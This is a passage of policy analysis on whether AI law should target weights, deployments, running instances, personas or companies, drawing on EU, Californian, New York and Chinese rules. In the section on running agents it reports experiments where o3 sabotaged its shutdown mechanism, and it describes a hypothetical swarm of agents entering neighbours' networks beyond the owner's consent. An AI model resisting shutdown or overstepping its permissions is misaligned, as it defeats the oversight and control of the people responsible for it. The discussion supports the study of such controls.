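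SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, went furthest in assigning responsibility for variants. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A smaller fine-tune would have produced a "derivative", and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it. That developer would therefore have been partly responsible for a stranger's small fine-tune, a heavy burden for a company that publishes its weights and never learns who has changed them.

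### Who answers for the nurse variant

In the EU, the developer of the original model remains the only provider of a general-purpose model in the nurse example. It has to document the model, give the second company the information needed to build on it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The second company is the provider of an AI system, the app, and has whatever duties the Act places on such providers. The general-purpose model rules do not require either company to describe the medical dialogues in the fine-tuning data, which the developer may never have seen, or to check how those dialogues affected the model's advice.

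The answer could be different if the second company had never held the weights. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission decides case by case who made such a modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If it decided that the developer made the modification, the developer's continuing duties would cover the variant, even though the data and the resulting behaviour would be the same as if the customer had held the weights.

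A more flexible reading of the guidelines might not help the user either. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, and the underlying criterion is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A model that has started giving bad medical advice has not become more general or more capable, and harm to the users of one app is probably too small to be systemic.

If the Diffusion Rule were enforced, the second company would need a licence or an exception to move the variant between the two countries where the app runs, and would have to store it securely. Under SB 53, that company would have no duties as a frontier developer. The original developer would have to report on substantial modifications it made itself, but not on the second company's.

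### Whether compute is a fair measure of change

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It is a worse proxy for how a modification has changed a model, because it measures the amount of training and not what the training taught. A company could use the same 10^22 operations to teach a model the vocabulary of Maltese property law or to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Experiments strengthen this objection by showing that slight fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly.

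There is also little evidence for setting the line at one third in particular. The Commission supported its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models with estimates for eight real models, but it based the one-third line on an "expectation" that this much further training would change a model significantly. The Diffusion Rule's quarter and SB 1047's 3×10^25, which is 30 percent of that bill's main threshold, are close to one third, but the similarity seems to reflect convention more than evidence.

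The guidelines also contain no rule for adding up changes by different companies. Three firms in succession could each add 30 percent of the original computing, nearly doubling the total, perhaps without any of them crossing the threshold to become a provider.

One argument for a compute threshold is that a company can calculate its compute use before training starts. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, which is precise enough when most modifications fall below the threshold by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A compute threshold also spares small firms. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that a small modification should not burden them with all the obligations. If a firm that rented 64 chips for four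 days had to carry out a full systemic-risk assessment, it would probably either not fine-tune at all or hide that it had.

This argument supports using compute to decide who takes on a large developer's duties, but it is a poor reason to leave smaller modifications unchecked. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the compute threshold and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. So for now, most outsiders who modify a general-purpose model take on no duties as its provider, regardless of what the modification does.

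The guidelines' criterion for when a fine-tuned model counts as new may not be final, because the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so someone who modifies a model may eventually challenge the criterion in court.

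### Re-testing and substantial modification

Regulators could instead require new tests after any change to the weights. This would cover the nurse variant, because the tests would measure the result of the fine-tuning and not its size. A full evaluation after every change would be far too expensive for small firms, but a lighter duty might work. The developer could supply a standard set of safety tests with the weights, and the modifier could run them on both the original and the variant and report any marked deterioration. The modifier would not need to know how the original was trained. The tests would have to cover the right subject, because a set designed around weapons and hacking would probably miss bad medical advice.

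A "substantial modification" test relies on judgement instead. The AI Act already has one for high-risk AI systems. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A similar test for models might well cover the conversion of a general assistant into a nurse, even if it took little compute. However, a company may learn that its change was substantial only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 reduces this uncertainty by letting large developers write their own criteria, but a developer that would rather not publish another report has an incentive to choose criteria that few changes would meet.

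Regulators could combine the two approaches with a compute threshold. Heavy duties would still apply only after a large amount of further training, but anyone who changed the weights and offered the result to the public would have to run a short set of tests suited to its purpose. For the nurse app, those tests would need to include the system prompt that forbids referrals to a doctor, because the variant might pass without it.

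## The case for regulating deployments and running instances

The instruction that forbids the AI nurse to send anyone to a doctor is part of the deployment, as are the filters, the tools, any stored memory and the description that leads a worried user to expect a nurse. A rule about weights gives nobody a reason to look for that instruction, because it isn't in the weights. The argument for regulating use starts from cases like this. People are harmed in particular settings, and the company that puts a model into a setting makes many of the choices that determine how severe the harm can be.

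### The same weights in different jobs

Suppose the developer in the nurse example also licenses its model to a software firm that uses it to write test code and to a recruitment agency that uses it to rank applicants. The weights are identical, but the software firm can fix a mistake in an afternoon, while a mistake in the ranking may keep an applicant from getting a job. A rule based only on the weights has to burden both customers equally or exempt both.

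*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine kinds of job and lists the EU laws that each kind triggers. It argues that architecture hardly matters, because most agents are language models that call tools. The rules depend on the field an agent works in, the outside actions it can take and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that answers customers and issues refunds mainly triggers transparency and data-protection duties. If the company then uses the agent's output in credit or insurance decisions, the agent can become a high-risk system under the AI Act, even though its weights haven't changed.

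Tools are another reason to regulate deployments. A model on its own only produces outputs, and another part of the system has to turn them into an email, a payment or a deleted file. Whoever sets up the deployment gives the model that ability. Sun and colleagues count an agent's memory stores and tools as parts of the system, not the model. A company can disconnect a tool in minutes, whereas retraining the model to use it better would take much longer and might not work.

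The developers convicted in the AlienChat case argued that their app merely exposed an ability to write sexual content that was inherent in another company's language model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at the developers' changes to system prompts, their safety settings and their interaction design. Another company could presumably have used the same model to build a different product, such as a homework helper.

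EU legislators took a similar approach to "nudification" apps, which produce fake intimate images of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, has banned them since 2 December 2026. Its recitals state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended to produce fake intimate images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. But the recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as filters and abuse detection, so a rule triggered by use can still require someone to change the weights.

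### Models, systems and deployers in the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under Recital 97, in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. When one company builds an agent on another's general-purpose model, Nannini and colleagues treat the model and the agent as separate regulated objects. The model's provider has the duties for general-purpose models, while the agent's provider and deployer have the duties for systems.

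The duties that the EU AI Act places on a system depend on how the system is used. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. It classes a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, and meets certain conditions. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and AI-generated media. Most other systems have hardly any duties under the Act. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that about 85% of systems would fall into this last group.

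The EU AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on providers. They have to manage risks, use suitable data, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions for deployers and register the system in an EU database. Article 26 gives deployers narrower duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 2, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used there.

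The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

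Because of that exemption, the European Union had to say how to count copies. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same "type and model" share its exemption as long as the design stays the same. This rule works well for X-ray machines, but it will be harder to apply to a chatbot whose owner rewrites the system prompt every week, because someone has to decide which rewrites change the design.

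The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on them in July. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *EU AI Act update*, the guidelines list AI agents alongside chatbots and companion devices as systems that may interact directly with people. Providers of such systems must make clear, no later than the first interaction, that the user is dealing with an AI.

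In the nurse example, the second company's duties depend largely on how it describes its app. If it sells the nurse as a tool for diagnosis or treatment, the app may count as a medical device and a high-risk system, with duties from August 2028. If it sells the nurse as one of six characters to chat with, it probably has to do little more than disclose that she is an AI. Classifying systems by intended purpose therefore gives companies a reason to state a modest one. Because the two companies are unrelated, a national authority would supervise the app and the Commission would supervise the model. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, generally supervises a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same corporate group made both.

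### Duties for one running agent

A deployment rule treats all 40,000 of the app's conversations alike, which is probably good enough while they only produce text. It works less well once an instance can spend money or change files, because two instances of the same product may act for different people, have different permissions and fail independently.

Permissions are the most useful thing to regulate at this level. An instance should be able to reach only the accounts, tools and data that its task requires. Nannini and colleagues argue for enforcing such limits outside the model. An instruction in the system prompt is a weak barrier, since a user or a malicious web page may cause the model to ignore it. If the instance has no password for the payroll system, an attacker who gets the model to ignore its instructions still can't use it to reach payroll data.

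A log should record what the instance received, which tools it used and what it did. Because the instance disappears when its task ends, investigators may have nothing else to examine. But the nurse app's logs would contain thousands of people's medical worries, so the same rule would have to limit what the company keeps and who can read it.

The log should also record the instance's principal, the person or company it acts for. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to tie transactions to identifiable people.

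Someone must be able to suspend a single instance without shutting down the whole service, and the mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added a statement that the computer hosted the model's only copy, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more often.

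Finally, permissions should expire when the task ends, or after a fixed time unless a person renews them. Otherwise a forgotten agent may keep a working password for months. The log has to be kept after the agent stops running.

The company would build these controls into the deployment once, and an inspector could test them on a sample, since no regulator could inspect all 40,000 instances. The duties concern individual instances, but the company is responsible for meeting them, and the regulator would inspect the deployment.

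Official guidance includes some of these measures in general terms. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework for AI agents, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. Under the framework, organisations should assess and bound risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to act responsibly. Limited permissions, logs and a way to suspend an agent fit the guidance on risks and controls, and human accountability requires a named principal. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents supplied by other companies. The authority updated the framework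 on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

The EU has been less specific. The European Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary". The 2026 amendment did add the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that outside assessors use to describe which systems they can assess.

Memory creates a further difficulty for the Act, because an agent that stores what it learns may come to behave differently from the one the provider assessed. If the provider did not plan for the change, it may count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is a good reason to look at individual instances within a deployment, since two agents that start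 with the same weights and prompt may need different treatment after six months of different memories.

### Subagents, several companies and agents that vanish

All these duties are easiest to apply when one company's agent works for one person. Arbel and colleagues describe a much harder case, set in 2030. A phone owner accepts the Claude app's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and nearby access points. The owner's Alexa coordinates with the others, and the connection improves.

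Three months later, the FBI arrives. Some agent had found weak security settings and entered default passwords, and the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service. An agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had authorised one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that build, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

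Strict permissions would have helped most here. The owner agreed to have the connection optimised. If that consent had let the agents contact only the owner's devices, and no subagent could receive more access than its parent, the Claude copies could not have joined a neighbour's network, no matter who proposed it. Nobody would have had to work out how many agents there were. But the limit would bind only agents running inside the software that enforced it, and the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost ran elsewhere.

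Logs would have helped the investigators if every company had kept them, but an agent's name in a log proves little, since anyone can call an agent Claude. Arbel and colleagues describe a variation in which a criminal sets a GPT-7 instance to build a network of hijacked machines, and it starts fifteen Qwen agents that lay a trap for an innocent Claude. A log that named only the last agent to act would then point to the wrong culprit. Arbel and colleagues add that even honest users and developers have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because traceable agents expose them to liability.

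Naming a principal works for the original agent and its 17 copies, because they all served the phone's owner, but it fails for the mystery build, which appears to have taken prompts from both Alexa and MeshBoost. Suspension would have come three months late. Expiry could have made things worse, since the Qwen agents had already shut down and could no longer be questioned. Because of cases like this, Arbel and colleagues call for thick identity as well as thin, and they think thick identity would need a new kind of legal entity.

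Anita Srinivasan argued in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that liability law also has trouble with such groups of agents. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan accepts the principle but objects that such rules assume a single agent that a human authorised and whose developer a court can identify. Suppose company X's agent hands part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls on company Z's, and their interaction causes harm. No human chose that combination, and AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence.

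Older legal doctrines also fit multi-agent systems badly. Product liability rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Employers' liability for employees depends on someone having authorised the work. A court can divide a loss among several wrongdoers, but the injured person has to show what each contributed, and most of these systems don't record what passed between the agents. Srinivasan therefore wants legislators to require a verifiable identity for each agent and a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions and output, and who built it. Legislators would then set out how to divide liability, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

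No human chose the combination, but someone decided to let the coordinating agent choose from an open-ended pool, much as a homeowner lets a builder hire subcontractors, and a court could hold that person responsible for the decision. The AI Act already moves in this direction for high-risk systems. Article 25 requires their providers to have written agreements with the companies that supply tools and components, and the 2026 amendment lets authorities fine those who don't comply. A provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier its agent hasn't found yet, so a strict reading would limit high-risk agents to a list of approved partners. This would make them less flexible, but in recruitment or medicine that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

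The presumption against the coordinating agent's developer looks like the most useful of Srinivasan's suggestions on liability. It would give the developer a strong reason to keep records and refuse handoffs to agents that cannot identify themselves. It would work poorly if the coordinating agent used an open model on somebody's own computer, because the model's developer might not know the agent existed. In that case, it would be better to apply the presumption to the person or company running the agent.

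### Late rules and repeated work

The main objection to regulating use is that the rules apply late and duplicate work. A deployment rule takes effect when someone builds a product, and by then the weights may already be public. It may also require thousands of companies to check the same model. If 5,000 companies each spent 100 hours looking for a flaw from the original training, they would spend 500,000 hours on a job the developer could do once. Most would also do it worse, because they know little about how the developer trained the model.

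Compliance also requires a lot of paperwork. The compliance plan that Nannini and colleagues propose for agent providers has twelve steps and combines the AI Act with eight other EU instruments. The European Union conceded in its 2026 amendment that compliance was more burdensome than expected. It blamed late standards and slow national authorities more than the design of the rules, but people affected by high-risk systems still have to wait another 12 to 16 months for protection.

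Use-based rules can apply before a system has any users. The Act's high-risk duties, for example, require an assessment before a system goes on the market, so the objection that use-based rules apply too late is only partly fair. They do apply later than a rule about training, which matters most for open weights, because a deployer who intends to break the law will not do an assessment.

Defenders of use-based rules reply that only the deployer knows the setting. The developer in the nurse example licensed out a general-purpose model and may not have known about the nurse, the ban on referrals or the people who would ask her for advice. A developer also cannot test prompts that nobody has written yet. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can pass rigorous safety assessments and still behave in unintended ways once another company adds components.

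That is a good reason to divide the testing, but not to repeat it. The developer can test what all the products share and pass on the results, while the company that builds a product tests its own prompt, tools and data with the users it expects. The Act similarly divides responsibilities between a product's provider and the organizations that buy it. If 5,000 clinics buy the same high-risk app, its provider assesses it once, and the clinics follow the instructions and watch for problems.

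Deployers also need to report problems to developers and regulators. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers whether it poses systemic risk. Deployers are often the first to see how a model uses its tools in practice. If the nurse app and two unrelated products start giving the same bad advice, the fault probably lies in the weights they share. Each deployer can add a filter, but only the developer can correct the original model for future licensees.

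## The case for regulating personas

Users of the nurse app deal with one of its six characters rather than the deployment as a whole, and the character affects what they confide and how much of the reply they believe. A user with chest pains who is told not to bother with a doctor will probably laugh if the advice comes from a pirate character, but may stay at home if it comes from the nurse. The two conversations can share the same weights, fine-tuning and filters, so a rule based only on those would treat them the same.

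Different personas also lead people into different kinds of relationships. A programmer can test a coding assistant's code by running it. A lonely teenager who talks every night to a companion built on the same weights has no such check, and the risks are dependence, secrecy or a bad reply to a mention of suicide. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), describes companion chatbots as systems marketed to give emotional support and simulate friendships or romances. It accepts that they can comfort people as well as harm them.

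The persona is also the only target that ordinary users can identify in a complaint, since few know which model or variant they have been talking to.

Several legislatures have accepted much of this argument, although they don't use the word "persona". Human-like behaviour or a claimed role triggers the rules in their laws, and a company has to comply.

### California's companion laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not. The operator also may not let the chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing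 content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

SB 243 also gives operators duties towards users they know to be minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. California has since repealed those duties and written much stricter ones in a second statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The governor signed the statute, named Adam's Law after the teenager Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Raine died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027 and most of the new duties on 1 July, which would leave known minors with fewer specific protections for six months.

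Adam's Law comes close to regulating a character's personality. An operator that admits children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious or human, simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or flattering the child excessively. It must also try to prevent the chatbot from discouraging a child from taking health concerns to a professional. These rules cover the nurse's system prompt almost exactly, but only if the user is under 18.

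The law also addresses apps that contain several companions. Operators must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and "substantial modification" means any update that materially changes its functionality or performance. Unlike the European Commission's test for modified models, this definition doesn't depend on computing power, so rewriting a system prompt could qualify. But an operator may cover a "comparable set" of chatbots with a single assessment. The nurse app's owner would presumably argue that its six characters are comparable, but a nurse and a pirate are not very comparable in the respect that matters here, and the statute contains no test for comparability.

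### Protected titles

California's other law in this area applies older bans to AI. These bans forbid people without the right training to call themselves doctors or nurses, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 489* (2025), dates the first of them to 1980. They explicitly covered only people and corporations. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) made them enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected term in its advertising or functionality. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice.

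This law fits the nurse best. A licensing board could seek an injunction without showing that the advice was wrong, that the fine-tuning caused it or that anyone was hurt. A disclaimer that the nurse is an AI might rebut a claim that it poses as a licensed human, but perhaps not a claim that it uses a protected title. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, but the law leaves open whether a name displayed in 6,000 conversations counts once or 6,000 times.

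AB 489 does less for harmed users, because it gives the boards power to act but creates no new claim for damages. SB 243 lets injured people sue, but an adult who followed bad advice about chest pains would have to connect the injury to a missing disclosure or suicide protocol.

Other states have restricted the service as well as the title. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada passed laws on the use of AI in licensed mental health care (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Those laws don't define chatbots.

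### New York's two laws

New York has regulated AI companions since November 2025. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. Operators must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues.

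A second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes much further for minors. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 October, lists 12 "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or that it has human emotions. It may not imply a personal or professional relationship, offer personal opinions, flatter, or use what the minor disclosed in an earlier session about health or private life. Operators must check users' ages before offering any of these features, so the law also affects adults.

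Its scope is also far wider than the 2025 law's. It covers any generative AI system with a conversational interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes nearly every general chatbot. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, said that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a homework helper that tells a 16-year-old whether an essay is any good is giving something very like an opinion.

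Exemptions for coding assistants show how much the drafting matters. SB 243 exempts a bot "used only for" technical assistance and similar purposes. New York's 2025 law exempts a system primarily designed and marketed for such work. Its 2026 law exempts the system only if the company offers it solely for that purpose and it can't respond on other topics. Most coding assistants use general-purpose weights and will discuss a break-up if a user brings one up. Such an assistant is probably exempt under New York's 2025 law, but its owner would have to add a filter for it to be exempt under the 2026 law. SB 243's exemption depends on how people use the product, the 2025 law's on how the company presents it, and the 2026 law's partly on what it can do.

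California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which the governor vetoed, proposed an even stricter test of ability. It would have kept children away from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. A general-purpose model can usually play a harmful character if someone tries hard enough, so such a test shifts the focus from the character back to the weights.

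### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's national rules on human-like AI services were issued on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality, including its ways of thinking and talking, and keep up an emotional exchange with the user (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). Providers may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes the rules as the first in China to treat "anthropomorphic inducement" as the central risk. In the firm's view, an AI designed to respond to someone's emotional needs over a long period is no longer a neutral tool.

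Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the rules make providers liable. It is less clear who the provider is. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the rules need to define the service better and state more clearly who is regulated. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In the nurse example, the company that runs the app would presumably have different duties from the developer that licensed the weights to it.

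| Law | Trigger | Duty-holder | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbot capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Operator | Injured users can seek an injunction and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | The same kind of chatbot, if offered to children | Operator | Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for intent; children can sue for actual harm |
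| California AB 489 | Wording that implies a health care licence | Developer or deployer | Licensing boards can seek injunctions; each use is a separate violation |
| New York, 2025 law | System designed to simulate a human-like relationship | Operator | The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 law (from January 2027) | Any of 12 features in a chatbot offered to minors | Operator | The attorney general can seek an injunction, damages, up to $25,000 per violation and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |
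| China's interim measures | Simulated personality in continuing emotional interaction | Provider | Providers are liable for non-compliance |

All six laws put the duty on a company. Where the American penalties depend on a count, it is of violations, days, affected children or uses of a title, so no court has to decide how many AIs were involved. New York's 2026 law is unusual because its remedy can extend to the model, even though its trigger doesn't depend on the model. If an operator unlawfully obtained data from minors and fine-tuned a model on it, the attorney general could ask a court to order the fine-tuned model destroyed.

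Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states this year. An earlier edition, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), listed 16 enacted laws, five of them from 2025, in 15 states. The autumn signings in California and New York bring the total to at least 18. The tracker has a separate column for limits on "humanized" or emotional systems, such as chatbots that simulate loneliness or encourage users to keep secrets. Gluck and Fryc warn that definitions of "chatbot" vary widely, so the same product may face different duties in neighbouring states.

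### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American lawsuit about a persona concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app for writing and talking to characters, and had become attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he told the character about suicidal thoughts, and in their last exchange it urged him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back.

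The harm reached Setzer through the Daenerys character, but in her ruling of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway located the alleged fault that the law could address in the app's design. She let most of the claims go ahead, and held that the app counted as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects.

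The judge also allowed a negligence claim over the company's decision to release the app in that form, and a claim under Florida's consumer law over characters that allegedly passed themselves off as real people or licensed therapists. The consumer-law claim, which concerned deception, is the closest the ruling came to treating a persona as the problem.

She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no higher court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling therefore decided only that the claims could proceed.

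By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with any character, a change it made in November 2025. This was much broader than removing Daenerys, and more sensible, because a lonely 14-year-old could have become attached to another character the same evening.

### Characters that users write, rename or change

The main weakness of personas as a target for regulation is that they are numerous and easy to change. A user wrote the Daenerys character, and no regulator could approve every character on a platform with millions of them. A company can rename a character in seconds. A character can also drift over a long conversation, as when a cheerful tutor gradually becomes a confidant, and researchers have begun to measure such shifts inside models. Removing a character also leaves the weights unchanged, along with any fault in them.

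These objections would defeat a law that licensed individual characters or banned them by name, but none of the laws above does that. SB 243 still applies to a companion renamed from Luna to Stella, because the companion can still sustain a relationship. New York's 2026 law covers an unsafe feature that appears "at any point" in an interaction, so it covers drift. User-written characters are a harder case because the operator hasn't chosen the words. It still chose to offer the tool, though, and a duty to take reasonable measures can apply to filters and age checks that work across every character.

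AB 489 is easier to evade because it depends on wording. If the second company renamed its nurse "Joy, your health friend", a licensing board would have to argue that the new name still implied a licence. The advice might be just as dangerous, but fewer users would mistake Joy for a trained professional, which is the aim of a law on titles.

Defenders of persona rules can give the same reply to the objection that these rules leave the weights untouched. Consumer law has long regulated how sellers present a product separately from how they make it. A court can stop a company from selling sugar pills as medicine without closing the sugar refinery. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. Whether the product also has a dangerous defect is a separate question that needs its own rule.

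This argument is convincing for rules against deception, such as AB 489 and the duty to disclose that a companion is not human. It is less convincing for New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions, because a user can know that a chatbot is a machine and still enjoy its compliments. Those bans rest instead on the idea that some relationships are bad for children even when nobody is deceived. They are also more exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because American courts do not protect misleading advertising but are wary of laws that restrict speech because of its content. *Garcia* ended before a higher court could decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

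The duties and remedies in persona rules largely amount to regulation of deployments, since the operator has to comply by changing the prompt, the filters or the age checks. The persona is still useful for deciding when those duties apply, because a rule based on it can cover a companion without covering a coding assistant, which a rule based on the weights or a list of technical components could not do.

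### The retirement of GPT-4o

Persona laws mostly treat attachment as a danger, but some users see the loss of a persona as the harm. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT from May 2024. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu. Users protested at once, and many said they had lost a friend or companion. One wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was wearing the skin of a dead friend. Within days OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers.

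OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. The company acknowledged that some of them preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and pointed to new settings that let users make its later models friendlier.

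These people still had their accounts, their old conversations and the name ChatGPT, but the weights had changed and the replies had a different manner. This suggests that a persona doesn't transfer easily to a new model even when everything around it stays the same. Yet the users can't have been attached to one particular set of weights, because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times under the same name. In April 2025 it withdrew one of those updates within days because the model had become far too flattering. The users seem to have cared about a recognisable pattern of behaviour that survived some changes of weights and not others. The protests are weak evidence of how precisely they could recognise it, because the people who posted were the most upset and nobody had asked them to pick out the old model in a blind comparison.

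The California and New York laws described here give these users no right to keep a persona, or even to advance notice of its withdrawal. A right to keep one would be hard to write. A court would have to decide whether the friendlier settings on a later model had preserved GPT-4o's character or only imitated it, and OpenAI might have to keep running a model it considered worse or less safe. A duty to give notice and let users export their conversations would avoid these problems. It would apply when a company withdrew a product that people use as a companion, so no one would have to decide whether the companion still existed.

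## The case for regulating the company instead of the AI

OpenAI kept its name, assets and officers when it replaced GPT-4o, so the company remained easy to identify even as users argued about whether the new model was the same companion. A law could therefore use the developer to determine when its rules apply, whatever form the developer's AI takes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company instead of the AI in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They address only the most advanced AI, which they thought five to ten American firms were developing, and dangers such as help with biological weapons or a model that deceives its own developer.

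### The $1 billion trigger

The sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. "Advanced" roughly means work on broadly capable models that reason about as well as a typical person, or better. The $1 billion figure is an illustration. A legislature could choose another, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

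The paper leaves open what a covered company would have to do, and the two authors say they may disagree about it. At a minimum, the company might have to disclose how it trains and tests its models and how it guards against sabotage by staff. A stricter law could require a written plan for new risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble the regulation of nuclear power stations, with operating licences, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

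American regulators already supervise many financial institutions as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one at a time, because a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. The comparison works well for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps changing, but a developer no longer controls weights it has published, much as a drug manufacturer no longer controls a pill it has sold.

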